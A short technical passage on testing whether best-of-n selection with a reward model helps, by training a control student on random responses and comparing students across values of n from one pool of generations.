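The most direct test of whether selection helps is to train a control student. Lambert suggests training one student on the top-scored response to each prompt and another on a random response from the same pool. If the first is no better, the reward model or the candidates are not informative on those prompts. The same test can compare values of n, because a pool of 32 responses per prompt already contains training sets for best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-32. Each additional student requires another training run but no new generations, and comparing the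 students' true rewards on held-out prompts shows which n produced the best one.
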